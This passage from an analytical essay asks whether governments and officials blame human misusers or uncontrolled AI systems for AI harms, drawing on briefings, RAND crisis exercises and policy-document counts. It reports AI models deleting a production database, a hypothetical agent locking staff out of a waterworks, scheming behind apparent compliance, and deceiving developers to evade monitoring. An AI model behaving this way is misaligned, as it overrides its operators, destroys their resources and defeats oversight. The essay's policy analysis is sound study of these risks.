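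An AI system's explanations of its own actions can make this worse. Lieu quotes an agent that deleted a software company's production database in April 2026 and afterwards wrote, "I decided to do it on my own". Language models learn from human writing to produce what a person might write in the circumstances, so the explanation reads like a confession but may not match what caused the deletion. Investigators who accept it may not ask why the company had given the agent permission to delete the database, and the company has no reason to encourage them to ask.

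The best reply is to insist on predictions made in advance. Engineers could put the data-centre agent in a simulated waterworks and vary one thing at a time. If it still locks the staff out when the cooling plant has plenty of water, the "cool computers" explanation is wrong. If it leaves the valves alone when somebody rewords the task, it probably has no stable goal, and the engineers should return to studying how the system works. Saying that an AI system had a goal does not excuse the people responsible for it, just as saying that a dog wanted food does not excuse its owner. One strong objection remains, because a simulation covers only the situations that somebody thought to include, and people are most tempted to talk about an AI system's goals when it has just done something that nobody thought of.

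### What a campaigner heard from UK parliamentarians

García Martínez encountered both too much and too little belief in machine minds. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 she briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians from several parties, usually with a colleague. Just over a third were from the House of Commons, about as many were from the House of Lords, and the rest were from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She also held eight meetings with staff alone. She estimates that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI and mostly used chatbots for simple tasks.

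She lists misconceptions that could derail a meeting, including the assumption that a system must be conscious or evil to scheme. Scheming here means pursuing its own aims while appearing to follow its developer's. Her answer, which is close to Dennett's, is that a system can scheme if it correctly works out that its developer's intended strategy is not the best one for its own long-term goals.

She posted the same account on the forum LessWrong under the name leticiagarcia (2025), and in a reply to a reader she described the opposite mistake. Some people believed that an engineer must have programmed whatever an AI system does. If people believe this, the data-centre story again has a human culprit, the person who wrote the instruction to close the valves. She tells these people that AI is "grown, not built", meaning that developers train a model on large amounts of data and its abilities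 emerge from the training without anyone having written them in.

Neither mistake stopped the campaign from winning support. One in three of the lawmakers agreed to back it publicly, endorsing both the worry that AI could wipe out humanity and a demand for rules on the most capable systems. People had told ControlAI at the start that no lawmaker would sign anything so strongly worded. García Martínez partly credits her method of opening with a 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies. She did this because she thought her own word would carry little weight.

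García Martínez reports that a third of an audience with little knowledge of AI endorsed a warning of extinction after a 45-minute meeting, which suggests that the story is less alien to politicians than the villain explanation implies. But she is an advocate reporting on her own campaign, and her sample was far from random. She began with parliamentarians who had shown an interest in AI, then wrote to others cold and met those who accepted. About 25 of the 650 members of the Commons took part. She does not report how many people thought that a scheming system must be evil, or whether those people were less likely to sign.

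The pledge was also about extinction and did not require signatories to name a culprit. A lawmaker who feared only that terrorists would use AI to make a pathogen could have signed it in good conscience. To find out whether naming the machine as the culprit reduces support, ControlAI would have had to brief half of its audience on misuse and half on misalignment, and compare the results.

Some of what she heard suggests more ordinary obstacles. She calls capacity the main limiting factor, because a member of the Commons typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" A parliamentarian assured her that a company's board would stop it from developing an AI system with unacceptable risks. The staffer doubted that the technology was powerful, and the parliamentarian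 doubted that its makers would be reckless. Both doubts apply as much to an AI model used by a terrorist as to a misaligned one.

### A story that resembles a film

A plot about machines that turn on humanity proves nothing about real machines, and neither does a warning's resemblance to such a plot. A more careful version of the objection is that if people fear AI because they have watched *The Terminator*, their fear is not independent evidence of danger. ICDS (2018), an Estonian think tank, quotes Paul Scharre, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, wondering whether anyone would fear such weapons if James Cameron had never made the films. The answer is to set the films aside and see what evidence remains. The data-centre agent does not have the human body, self-awareness or hatred of people that film machines tend to have.

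The films might also have the opposite effect and make a real danger look silly. Project Ploughshares' *The 'Black Mirror' spectre and autonomous weapons* claims that people often use the Terminator scenario to dismiss important questions about human control of weapons. If the villain explanation is right about fiction, this is the effect that matters, and it would have to influence officials.

The best-known experiment, *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), tested whether films increase public opposition to autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and television shows they had seen, from a list that included several with killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on the weapons, so that the films would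 be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" in the survey increased opposition.

The label made no significant difference, and neither did the order of the questions across the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons. Answering the film questions first strengthened opposition only among the most devoted viewers. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction.

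Carpenter had earlier described a wording test on the academic blog Duck of Minerva. A YouGov survey asked 500 Americans about autonomous "weapons" and another 500 about "lethal robots", and a second question compared "autonomous weapons" with "killer robots". The wording barely changed opinion. Most respondents opposed the weapons under every description, and nearly 40% were strongly opposed. One reader suggested that the label might trivialise the issue instead of frightening people, and Carpenter replied that it did not seem to have much effect either way. The 2018 article may draw on the same survey, so the two results should not count as independent confirmation.

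With 500 people in each half, chance could produce a gap of about six percentage points, so tests of this size can miss small effects. The result for devoted viewers is less certain because it comes from fewer people. It is also partly correlational, since the researchers decided who saw the film questions first but not who had spent years watching science fiction.

Other evidence suggests that context can change opinion even when a label does not. Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) reports that public support for autonomous weapons rose when researchers presented them as more necessary. Some specialists also credit films with far more influence than Young and Carpenter found. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru says in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* that pop culture has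 a "huge power" to shape people's thinking. She may be right about the effect of a lifetime of viewing, which a survey question about films cannot reproduce.

Young and Carpenter's experiment cannot settle whether fiction makes officials give less attention to loss of control. The researchers surveyed members of the public about weapons that armed forces would choose to build and use, not about a system that defies its makers. They measured opposition, and an official can oppose something in a survey without working on it. They also mainly tested whether films make people more afraid, whereas the villain explanation depends on films making officials less willing to take a warning seriously. That might happen even if no official is personally influenced by films. An official may find the data-centre story plausible and still leave it out of a briefing because she expects her minister to laugh.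 A private survey answer would not reveal that. Carpenter got closer to policymakers in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), which draws on interviews with leading campaigners against the weapons and on observation at their events, but campaigners are not officials either.

### Officials on films and machines

Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, plainly saw that warning about autonomous AI risked ridicule. Most of his annual public speech on threats to the country, given on 16 October 2025, concerned terrorism, Russia, Iran and China, but four short paragraphs near the end discussed "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control" (McCallum, 2025, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*). He said that he would choose his words carefully because of the risk of hype, and that he was not forecasting "Hollywood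 movie scenarios". He also addressed the second objection, saying that AI might never "mean" us harm but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause it.

Despite McCallum's care, the press coverage still brought up the films. Insurance Journal (2025) mentioned a system that becomes self-aware and tries to wipe out humanity. The Independent wrote that British spies had begun work on "rogue" AI. McCallum had not used that word, which became disputed after the Hugging Face attack.

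The speech is some evidence against the view that a career spent on human enemies stops officials from seeing the machine as a threat. McCallum told his audience that he was "MI5 born and bred", and he had been in a meeting with MI5's then director general when news came of the London bombings of July 2005. He still put autonomous AI among the risks his service should prepare for. He spent much less time on it than on Russia, but he called it a potential future risk, whereas his officers were already disrupting the Russian and Iranian plots he described.

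Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, had gone further at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. García Martínez quotes him as saying that risks might come not only from malicious actors but "from the models themselves", and that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. But she also observed that year that his government was more interested in economic growth and better public services, and that loss of control was not central to its message.

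At the House committee hearing where Beall testified, on 25 June 2025, the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, showed members a clip from *The Matrix*. He told them that they had just seen the last of humankind fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". He then warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate artificial general intelligence and would use it to surveil and suppress Americans, and said that the nightmare should be a wake-up call for Congress. Within a few sentences, he had moved from a rogue machine to a foreign government's use of AI. But he still treated the machine itself as a danger, saying that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until it was known to be safe, and he announced a bill that would require such systems to be aligned with human values.

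By September 2026 a senator could centre a campaign on the machine. On 3 September Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced legislation calling for a permanent ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. "Stop building machines that humans cannot control," he wrote, as quoted by Common Dreams. But he spoke after the summer's incidents, so his example is little evidence of how the story fared when it was still hypothetical.

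McCallum, Kyle, Krishnamoorthi and Sanders all took the machine story seriously, but people who find a warning absurd seldom give speeches about it. They may not say so in private either. García Martínez found parliamentarians too polite to tell her that a meeting had been a waste of time, so she judged their interest by whether they signed.

Even people who accept the machine as a culprit tend to bring back a human one. After warning about superintelligence, Beall said the danger would be greatest if a hostile nation like China built it first, and spoke of AI systems "in the wrong hands". Lieu drew three lessons from the Hugging Face attack, which were that AI models are relentless, that they are hard to contain, and that the model had done everything without malice. He then immediately asked what would happen when someone gave an AI model bad intent.

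## What players in a crisis exercise did when the attacker was an AI

In a crisis exercise run by RAND, an American policy research organisation, players first had to respond to an unknown attacker and then learned that it was a machine. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, which RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025.

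Each run lasted two hours. The players played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. RAND set the story 12 to 18 months in the future and told players to assume that politics and the weak points of American infrastructure had barely changed.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. It has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. An invented intelligence assessment describes similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is behind them. The players have to advise the president on whom to blame, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

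In the second turn, set a week later, a briefer confirms that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to act for themselves, for instance by taking over factories. Nobody controls them or knows their motives, and they do not communicate. The players then say what they would do now and whether their earlier advice still holds.

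Note-takers recorded the discussions, and RAND's analysts searched the notes for the judgements on which decisions depended. The findings therefore describe what players argued over and asked for. Smith and colleagues give no votes or transcripts.

### Why the players needed a culprit

Smith and colleagues title their first finding "Who, Exactly, Did This? Was There Any PRC [People's Republic of China] Involvement?" Players wanted very different things depending on the answers.

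| Culprit | Response that players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt China elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Rogue AI agent | Cooperate at once to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading | Essential partner |

Players saw that the United States could hardly rush forces towards Taiwan while asking Beijing for deep cooperation against an AI agent.

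Suppose, for illustration, that the committee thinks there is a 50% chance that China did it, a 30% chance that a rogue AI did and a 20% chance that terrorists did. If it responds as though China did it, it still has a 50% chance of being wrong. The possible mistakes also have different consequences. If the committee cooperates with China and China was the attacker, it may have told an enemy how American networks defend themselves. If it mobilises against China and the attacker was an AI, it risks war with a nuclear power and loses the partner it most needs while the agents keep spreading.

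Players in all four runs therefore suggested that the government invest in faster attribution of AI-enabled attacks. They also listed measures that would make sense whoever was behind the attack: stronger cyber defences for critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolation of data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. But they feared another attack, and said that uncertainty about what might come next would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive steps that were themselves disruptive.

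When the attacker is software, attribution also involves several questions. Players wanted a reliable way to find the agents' origin or owner, and a separate way to tell whether an attack was accidental or intentional. Investigators might, for example, trace the model to a Chinese laboratory, then find that an American company had rented it and that nobody had given it an order for a month. Neither the laboratory nor the company would be directing the attack. If the investigators stopped after tracing the code to the laboratory, they would be right about its origin but would give the committee the wrong culprit.

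The choice between accident and intention is also awkward, because the agents may have cut the power deliberately, as a step towards some goal, although no human meant them to. Under Shah and colleagues' definitions, that would be misalignment. If a president asked only whether someone had done this on purpose, either a yes or a no might be misleading.

In RAND's crisis exercise, identifying the attacker as an AI was very useful, mostly because it cleared China. There was nobody to arrest, as at the waterworks, where attribution had done little good.

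### What they asked for when it was an AI

In turn 2, players in every run wanted to attack the rogue agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics with a burst of energy. They also wanted to understand the agents' motives and psychology, partly so that somebody could try to communicate with them. Some suggested writing rules of engagement, which are instructions on when and how armed forces may use force.

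To do any of this, the government would have to study the model quickly, ideally by capturing copies of it. Many players pointed out that the people with the right skills mostly work for private companies, so the government might need a standing arrangement with AI laboratories.

Players also made requests that would be useful in an epidemic or a very large power cut. They wanted to switch off particular machines without switching off everything, which would require cooperation from the companies that make and run them, some of them abroad. They did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. They wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. In one run they realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephone networks, so the government would need another way to talk to its allies. In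 all four runs they called for cooperation with China, and they thought a back channel set up in advance would help.

Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, as a kind of civil defence. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery, and the players did not settle the disagreement.

These requests are mixed evidence on whether officials can treat a machine as an enemy. The players wanted to counterattack, to read the opponent's intentions and to have rules of engagement, all of which come from the model officials use for human enemies rather than for hazards such as floods. They thought they urgently needed to estimate the agents' intent, so in Singer's terms they did not give it a zero. This counts against the idea that people trained on human enemies will not look for motives in a machine.

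The players had very little to put into the model, however. Smith and colleagues describe the attacker as "an autonomous being that primarily inhabited cyberspace" and as an entirely new kind of threat. The players asked for ways to deter China and other states that might take advantage of the crisis, but their requests include no proposal to deter the agents themselves, perhaps because nobody could say what the agents would mind losing.

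Many players also thought that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible because, they said, the agents had already spread so far. This need not mean that the enemy model failed, since human-written malware in as many systems might have left them just as helpless. On balance, the exercise seems to show that players extended the enemy model to an AI without much difficulty, then found they lacked the means to act on it.

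Even a government that fully accepted an AI as its enemy may have no good weapon to use against it. Michael Vermeer, who helped write up the exercise, later examined three drastic options in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025): a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools sent after the rogue system. All three could fail, and all three could seriously harm the people they were supposed to protect.

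### Who played, and what RAND had decided beforehand

Most of the players were not officials. RAND's table of participants adds up to 50 people, of whom 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere and 17 were current or former US government principals or staff. Eleven of those 17 took part in the fourth run, which had no analysts. The third run had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior.

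The uneven mix of officials across runs strengthens the findings a little, because anything Smith and colleagues report in all four runs happened both in a room full of officials and in a room with almost none. But they do not separate the officials' statements from the analysts', so readers cannot check whether career officials were slower to accept the AI as a culprit.

The officials were not typical either. RAND first looked for people whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added agencies that advanced AI might affect and policymakers who had shown an interest in the subject. Anyone who found a robot insurgency implausible could decline the invitation. The centre's donors include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both long-standing funders of work on AI risk. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings, but the team says it chose to "lean into" loss of control when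 it designed the scenario.

The exercise's design also helps explain the importance of attribution. RAND withheld the attacker's identity in turn 1, and its list of decisions for that turn began with how to respond without knowing whom to blame, so players were bound to discuss it. Their view that the responses were mutually exclusive is more informative, though RAND's team, acting as their staffs, had presented the courses of action they were discussing.

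The exercise had no control group, which is a larger weakness for anyone comparing villains. Every group began with an unknown attacker and then learned that it was an AI. To find out how that discovery changed the players' requests, RAND would need to keep the deaths and damage the same, reveal China as the attacker in some runs and terrorists or AI agents in others, and compare what players asked for. Players who learned that the attacker was China might also have asked for backup systems, secure telephones and a psychological profile of the enemy. Girven, who has described the wider series for RAND, says its aim is preparedness rather than prediction, so the team had no particular reason to run such a comparison.

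The briefer in turn 2 also removed the doubt that would matter most in practice, which is whether AI agents were responsible. The rules of the game settled this, so players did not have to be persuaded. In a real crisis, the evidence might be partial for weeks, and an official who already suspected China could explain much of it away. The game also opens with 26 deaths, so it could not measure how much attention officials would have given the danger beforehand.

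### The same kind of exercise with other culprits

RAND ran a companion exercise about biological threats. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants, including senior government officials. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus that causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to get similar weapons.

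The players asked for measures that governments already take. They wanted to monitor proliferation, strengthen intelligence and counterintelligence, and above all improve disease surveillance and early warning. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular threat actors, and where to set the thresholds for deterrence and escalation. A nonproliferation official could have followed these debates without special knowledge of AI.

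A separate exercise suggests that security professionals find this kind of story easy to believe. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit in Washington, presented senior leaders at the 2025 Munich Security Conference with a fictional AI-assisted pandemic (NTI 2025). Counterterrorism professionals and technical experts found the scenario plausible and deeply concerning. NTI concluded that existing security regimes are not equipped for AI-enabled biological threats, although governments could intervene at several points.

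All this fits the claim that misuse suits the tools officials already have, but comparing Viral Uplift with Robot Insurgency is a poor test of it. Viral Uplift was about a pandemic and Robot Insurgency was about computer networks, and governments had public health agencies long before anyone worried about AI. The pandemic in Viral Uplift also began with an accident, so the scenario was not purely about misuse. And the players' first choice, disease surveillance, would detect a natural outbreak just as well.

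A fairer comparison would keep the cyberattack and change the attacker, and an exercise in Europe comes close. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France play cabinet ministers. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival published an equally capable model with few safeguards, so the ministers had no company to pressure.

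| | Robot Insurgency | Viral Uplift | European exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | Uncontrolled AI agents | An accidental release, with states and groups seeking weapons | Criminals misusing an AI model |
| Wanted in order to understand the threat | Rapid analysis of AI models, including their motives | Proliferation monitoring, intelligence, disease surveillance | Independent capacity to evaluate AI models |
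| Wanted or debated in order to counter it | Counterattack, targeted shutdowns | Restricting models or targeting actors | Restricting access to the model |

The European officials faced a human attacker, yet they could not assess the model without relying on its developer, had no agreed point at which a run of attacks became a national crisis, and did not know how exposed their own infrastructure was. Players in Robot Insurgency complained of similar gaps, so some of their difficulties probably came from AI and cyberattacks in general, whoever was behind them. Fewer of their requests applied only to an AI attacker, and these mainly concerned its psychology, attempts to communicate with it, and rules of engagement.

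Fast attacks cause trouble for defenders whether a human or an AI is behind them. In May 2026 the US Army held an exercise in which a crisis in the Indo-Pacific had turned into a cyberwar, and a human adversary used AI to launch repeated waves of attacks that adapted to the Army's defences. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the Army's principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, asked afterwards whether how much humans are involved in the response should depend on the situation. The same question would arise if an AI launched the attacks on its own.

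In Europe, too, having a villain did not settle whom to confront. The criminals were to blame, but the practical target was FlowGPT's developer, which the state had publicly supported and funded. To act against the developer, the state would have to admit a failure of governance and oppose a national asset. Shamir and colleagues list this among the issues that dominated all three sessions. Misuse can therefore be politically awkward for officials in a way that a foreign terrorist group is not.

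Participants in a Canadian workshop proposed different remedies for malicious users and for a rogue superintelligence. About 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, met in Ottawa in March 2025 to consider several futures for AI. *AI National Security Scenarios* lists the recommendations that participants raised. For malicious users, these included limits on the spread of dangerous AI systems, stronger digital defences and tighter access to the tools for making biological material. For a rogue superintelligence, participants proposed that nobody in any country should build one until a legitimate process had found the risk tolerable. This is stricter than nonproliferation, under which some governments may keep a technology that others are denied. The organisers chose the scenarios partly because they thought the risks were neglected, so the workshop does not show that the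 security officials would have raised a rogue system unprompted.

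## Which culprit official documents named, from 2023 to mid-2026

Official documents can show whether governments neglected the danger of a rogue AI system, once "attention" has a definite meaning. There are four measures of attention: whether a government mentions the danger, defines it well enough for two officials to agree on whether it has happened, gives somebody a legal duty to prevent it, and pays people to work on it. Mentioning a danger in a speech takes almost no effort, while defining it takes more work, imposing a legal duty takes more political effort, and employing staff costs money every year. The four measures can therefore give different results for the same danger, and they do for loss of control.

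### Mentions in nine prominent texts

The table covers nine well-known texts. A text names a malicious user if it warns of people, groups or states that would use AI to do harm. It names an uncontrolled system if it warns of AI that evades human control or acts against its makers' intentions. A phrase in a definition borrowed from another document does not count. The last two columns concern only the uncontrolled system.

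| Text | Malicious user | Uncontrolled system | Definition | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak's speech, October 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Yes | Yes | Partial | Yes, until January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Framework of Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King, April 2024 | Yes | No | No | No |
| NIST's draft AI 800-1, July 2024 | Yes | No | No | No |
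| Statement founding the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025 | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for companies that sign |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Partial | Yes |
| Hawley–Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Proposed |

All nine documents name a malicious user, and six also name an uncontrolled system. The three that leave out the uncontrolled system all came from Washington between April 2024 and June 2025. The nine are prominent texts rather than a representative sample, so they don't show how often officials in general mentioned an uncontrolled system.

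Officials can also name loss of control while stressing that it is unlikely. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, began with chemical and biological weapons, terrorists and criminals, and came last to loss of control, which he said might happen "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". He spent longer on it than he had on terrorists, but used much of that time to reassure people, telling them not to lose sleep over it and that some experts thought it would never happen. He still argued that leaders had to act because the consequences would be so serious.

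A week later, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union treated the two culprits almost equally. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) attributes substantial risks to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It pairs misuse with problems of control again when it asks developers to be open about their plans. But the signatories were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, fields in which officials were used to looking for human attackers.

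Three of the texts leave out the uncontrolled system. The four senators confined their framework for "extreme" AI risks to biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, and had foreign adversaries and other bad actors in mind. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote its draft guidance specifically about managing misuse, so the omission there is weak evidence of neglect.

The June 2025 statement is stronger evidence because it set priorities for a whole institution. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was turning the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and he directed it to focus on "demonstrable" risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also asked it to look for back doors and covert malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems. So he did allow for AI systems that misbehave in secret, but only those made by foreign rivals.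 The federal position was broader than his statement, though. A month later, the White House's AI Action Plan called for research on how to control and interpret AI systems.

### A count of 684 American documents

Nine texts are too few to measure a gap, but Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, counted how 684 US federal documents dealt with 24 kinds of AI risk. The last major activity on each document, such as its proposal or enactment, took place between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies that launched in July 2024 and is described in *Introducing AGORA*.

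Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, scored every document from 1 to 3 for each risk. A 1 meant the document did not mention the risk. A 2 meant it gave the risk a few sentences at most, with no specific measures. A 3 meant it set out measures in some detail, typically in a paragraph or more. General language about oversight did not qualify unless the document also addressed the risk itself.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of 684 | Documents with detailed measures |
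|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems, and attacks on them | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| AI that is not capable or reliable enough | 261 | 38% | 71 |
| Use of AI for cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm | 112 or 160 | 16% or 23% | 48 or 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities, whoever is to blame | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 9% | 16 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values | 38 | 6% | 10 |
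| Harm from several AI agents interacting | 9 | 1% | 1 |

The row on cyberattacks and weapons has two sets of figures because the paper's appendix, apparently by mistake, puts the definition of cyberattacks and weapons beside the heading for fraud and scams, and vice versa. The count is 112 mentions if the headings are right and 160 if the definitions are. The numbering in *The AI risk repository* (2024), from which the categories come, supports the higher figure.

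On either count, federal documents mentioned the use of AI for attacks and weapons about three or four times as often as they mentioned AI pursuing its own goals. They set out detailed measures to address attacks and weapons about five or six times as often. Most of that second gap exists because fewer documents mentioned AI pursuing its own goals at all. Of the 38 that did, 10 (26%) went into detail, compared with 43% for cyberattacks and weapons on the lower count. At that rate, 16 of the 38 would have gone into detail. A difference of six documents is too small to prove that officials who raised the subject then treated it more lightly.

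The size of the gap is uncertain because the category of dangerous capabilities, with 123 documents, does not separate the culprits. If all 123 were about misaligned systems and none overlapped with the 38, the total would be 161, level with the higher count for misuse. That assumption is extreme, because the category includes weapons development and cyber-offence as well as deception and self-proliferation, so some of its documents must be about misuse.

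The classifier might also have made mistakes. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a summary from the Georgetown centre that maintains AGORA, says that before the large count, researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which ran the classification, reports that the model tended to flag a risk where a document merely used governance language. An earlier version of the initiative's website, *AI Governance Map*, warned readers to disregard the count for "governance failure" because the model misapplied the term. A systematic validation study was still under way in 2026.

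Misuse would still be ahead even if the counts contained fairly large errors. If a quarter of the 112 documents in the lower misuse count were wrongly included, and the model had missed a third of the documents about AI with its own goals, the corrected figures would be 84 for misuse and 57 for AI with its own goals.

AGORA's scope probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. The archive leaves out most general laws, including those a person would break by using AI to release a pathogen or hack into a waterworks. No comparable body of existing law applies to an AI system that does the same thing without being told to. The archive also excludes secret documents, which could widen or narrow the gap. A narrow bill that never passed counts as much as a presidential order.

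Officials also wrote about dangers that have no villain. Unreliable AI appears in 261 documents, far more than the use of AI for attacks. "Loss of human agency and autonomy", the category closest to passive loss of control, appears in 64, compared with 38 for AI with its own goals. The match is only rough, because the category includes people whose judgement weakens as they rely on AI as well as institutions that hand over decisions.

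A lower count isn't necessarily a fault. Uuk and colleagues warn that overestimating the danger of loss of control could distract regulators from harms that are more immediate and easier to measure, though they think the uncertainty is large enough to justify sustained study. Hung and colleagues compared their counts with expert opinion on how vulnerable each sector of the economy was, but they did not test whether misaligned systems received less attention than they deserved.

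### Definitions that disagree

Loss of control had no official definition in 2023. By late 2025 it had several, and they differed. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research compared the two definitions that had emerged from the widest consultation, those in the first International AI Safety Report and the EU code. The EU code covers situations in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Unlike the report, it does not require the loss to be irreversible or nearly so.

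Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" much more broadly, as any one of seven kinds of behaviour. These include deviating from rules set by the system's designers or operators, and operating "beyond the scope intended". The last is unpredictable behaviour that is "harmful to humanity". The grammar suggests that only this last kind has to be harmful. If so, a customer service chatbot offering an unauthorised refund would count as a loss-of-control scenario.

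The data-centre agent would meet the Hawley–Blumenthal definition as soon as it broke into the waterworks. It would meet the EU's if the company tried and failed to shut it down. It would not meet the report's definition as long as engineers could regain control at a reasonable cost. Three officials, each using a different definition, could therefore agree on the facts of the incident and disagree about whether anyone had lost control.

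Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, drew 12 scenarios from them and proposed three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" covers harm too small or too easily contained to reach the economic threshold that US agencies use for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but not impossible to contain. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. The waterworks emergency would probably start as a deviation and become bounded if the agent spread to other cities. Stix and colleagues worry that without such distinctions officials will exaggerate small failures, and that people will then dismiss the whole subject as speculative.

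"Loss of control" already had other meanings in government. Stix and colleagues found that in American defence documents it can refer to an adversary taking over an autonomous or nuclear weapon. In cybersecurity it can mean unauthorised access to personal information, and in aviation an aircraft leaving its intended flight path. A search for the phrase in Pentagon papers could therefore turn up many concerns about human enemies, and a defence official could agree that loss of control is a grave danger while picturing a different culprit than an AI researcher would.

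The Bletchley Declaration defined neither misuse nor "issues of control". But anyone drafting rules on misuse could borrow definitions from existing law, such as those of a biological weapon or an illegal intrusion.

### Duties on developers

The duties imposed on companies are the strongest evidence that officials considered misaligned AI as well as malicious humans. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies that trained the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Its definition of these models gave three examples of dangerous abilities: making it easier for non-experts to produce weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. This removed the reporting duty for both culprits at once, so it is no evidence that either worried him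 less than the other.

Later that year, two jurisdictions imposed more specific duties. Companies that sign the EU code agree to assess and reduce four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; cyber-offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a way to show that it complies with the EU's binding AI Act.

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, including at least two kinds in which the model itself may be the culprit. One is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. Another is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

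In the waterworks example, the developer would have to report the incident if a hospital patient died because the water ran out, but might not have to if the tankers arrived in time and nobody was hurt, even though the agent had done the same thing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) cites a comparison of SB 53 with the EU's AI Act that found this weakness in both. Neither law requires developers to report near misses or provides a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report.

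The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would go further by having the US Department of Energy evaluate how likely advanced systems are to cause loss-of-control scenarios, alongside dangers such as weaponisation by foreign adversaries. It creates no duty until Congress passes it, so on this measure it counts for less than the Californian law.

Schwab and colleagues' survey suggests that California and the EU are unusual. They examined rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, and recorded missing rules as carefully as existing ones. Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models.

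Prohibitions in these jurisdictions addressed what a person or organisation does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. That is close to the gap in mentions that Hung and colleagues found in the United States, but it doesn't measure quite the same thing. For example, a ban on models that can design a pathogen concerns what a system can do, but its purpose may still be to stop terrorists. The imbalance does suggest how these prohibitions could fail to cover the data-centre agent, since a ban on breaking into waterworks would be awkward to apply when no person had decided to break in.

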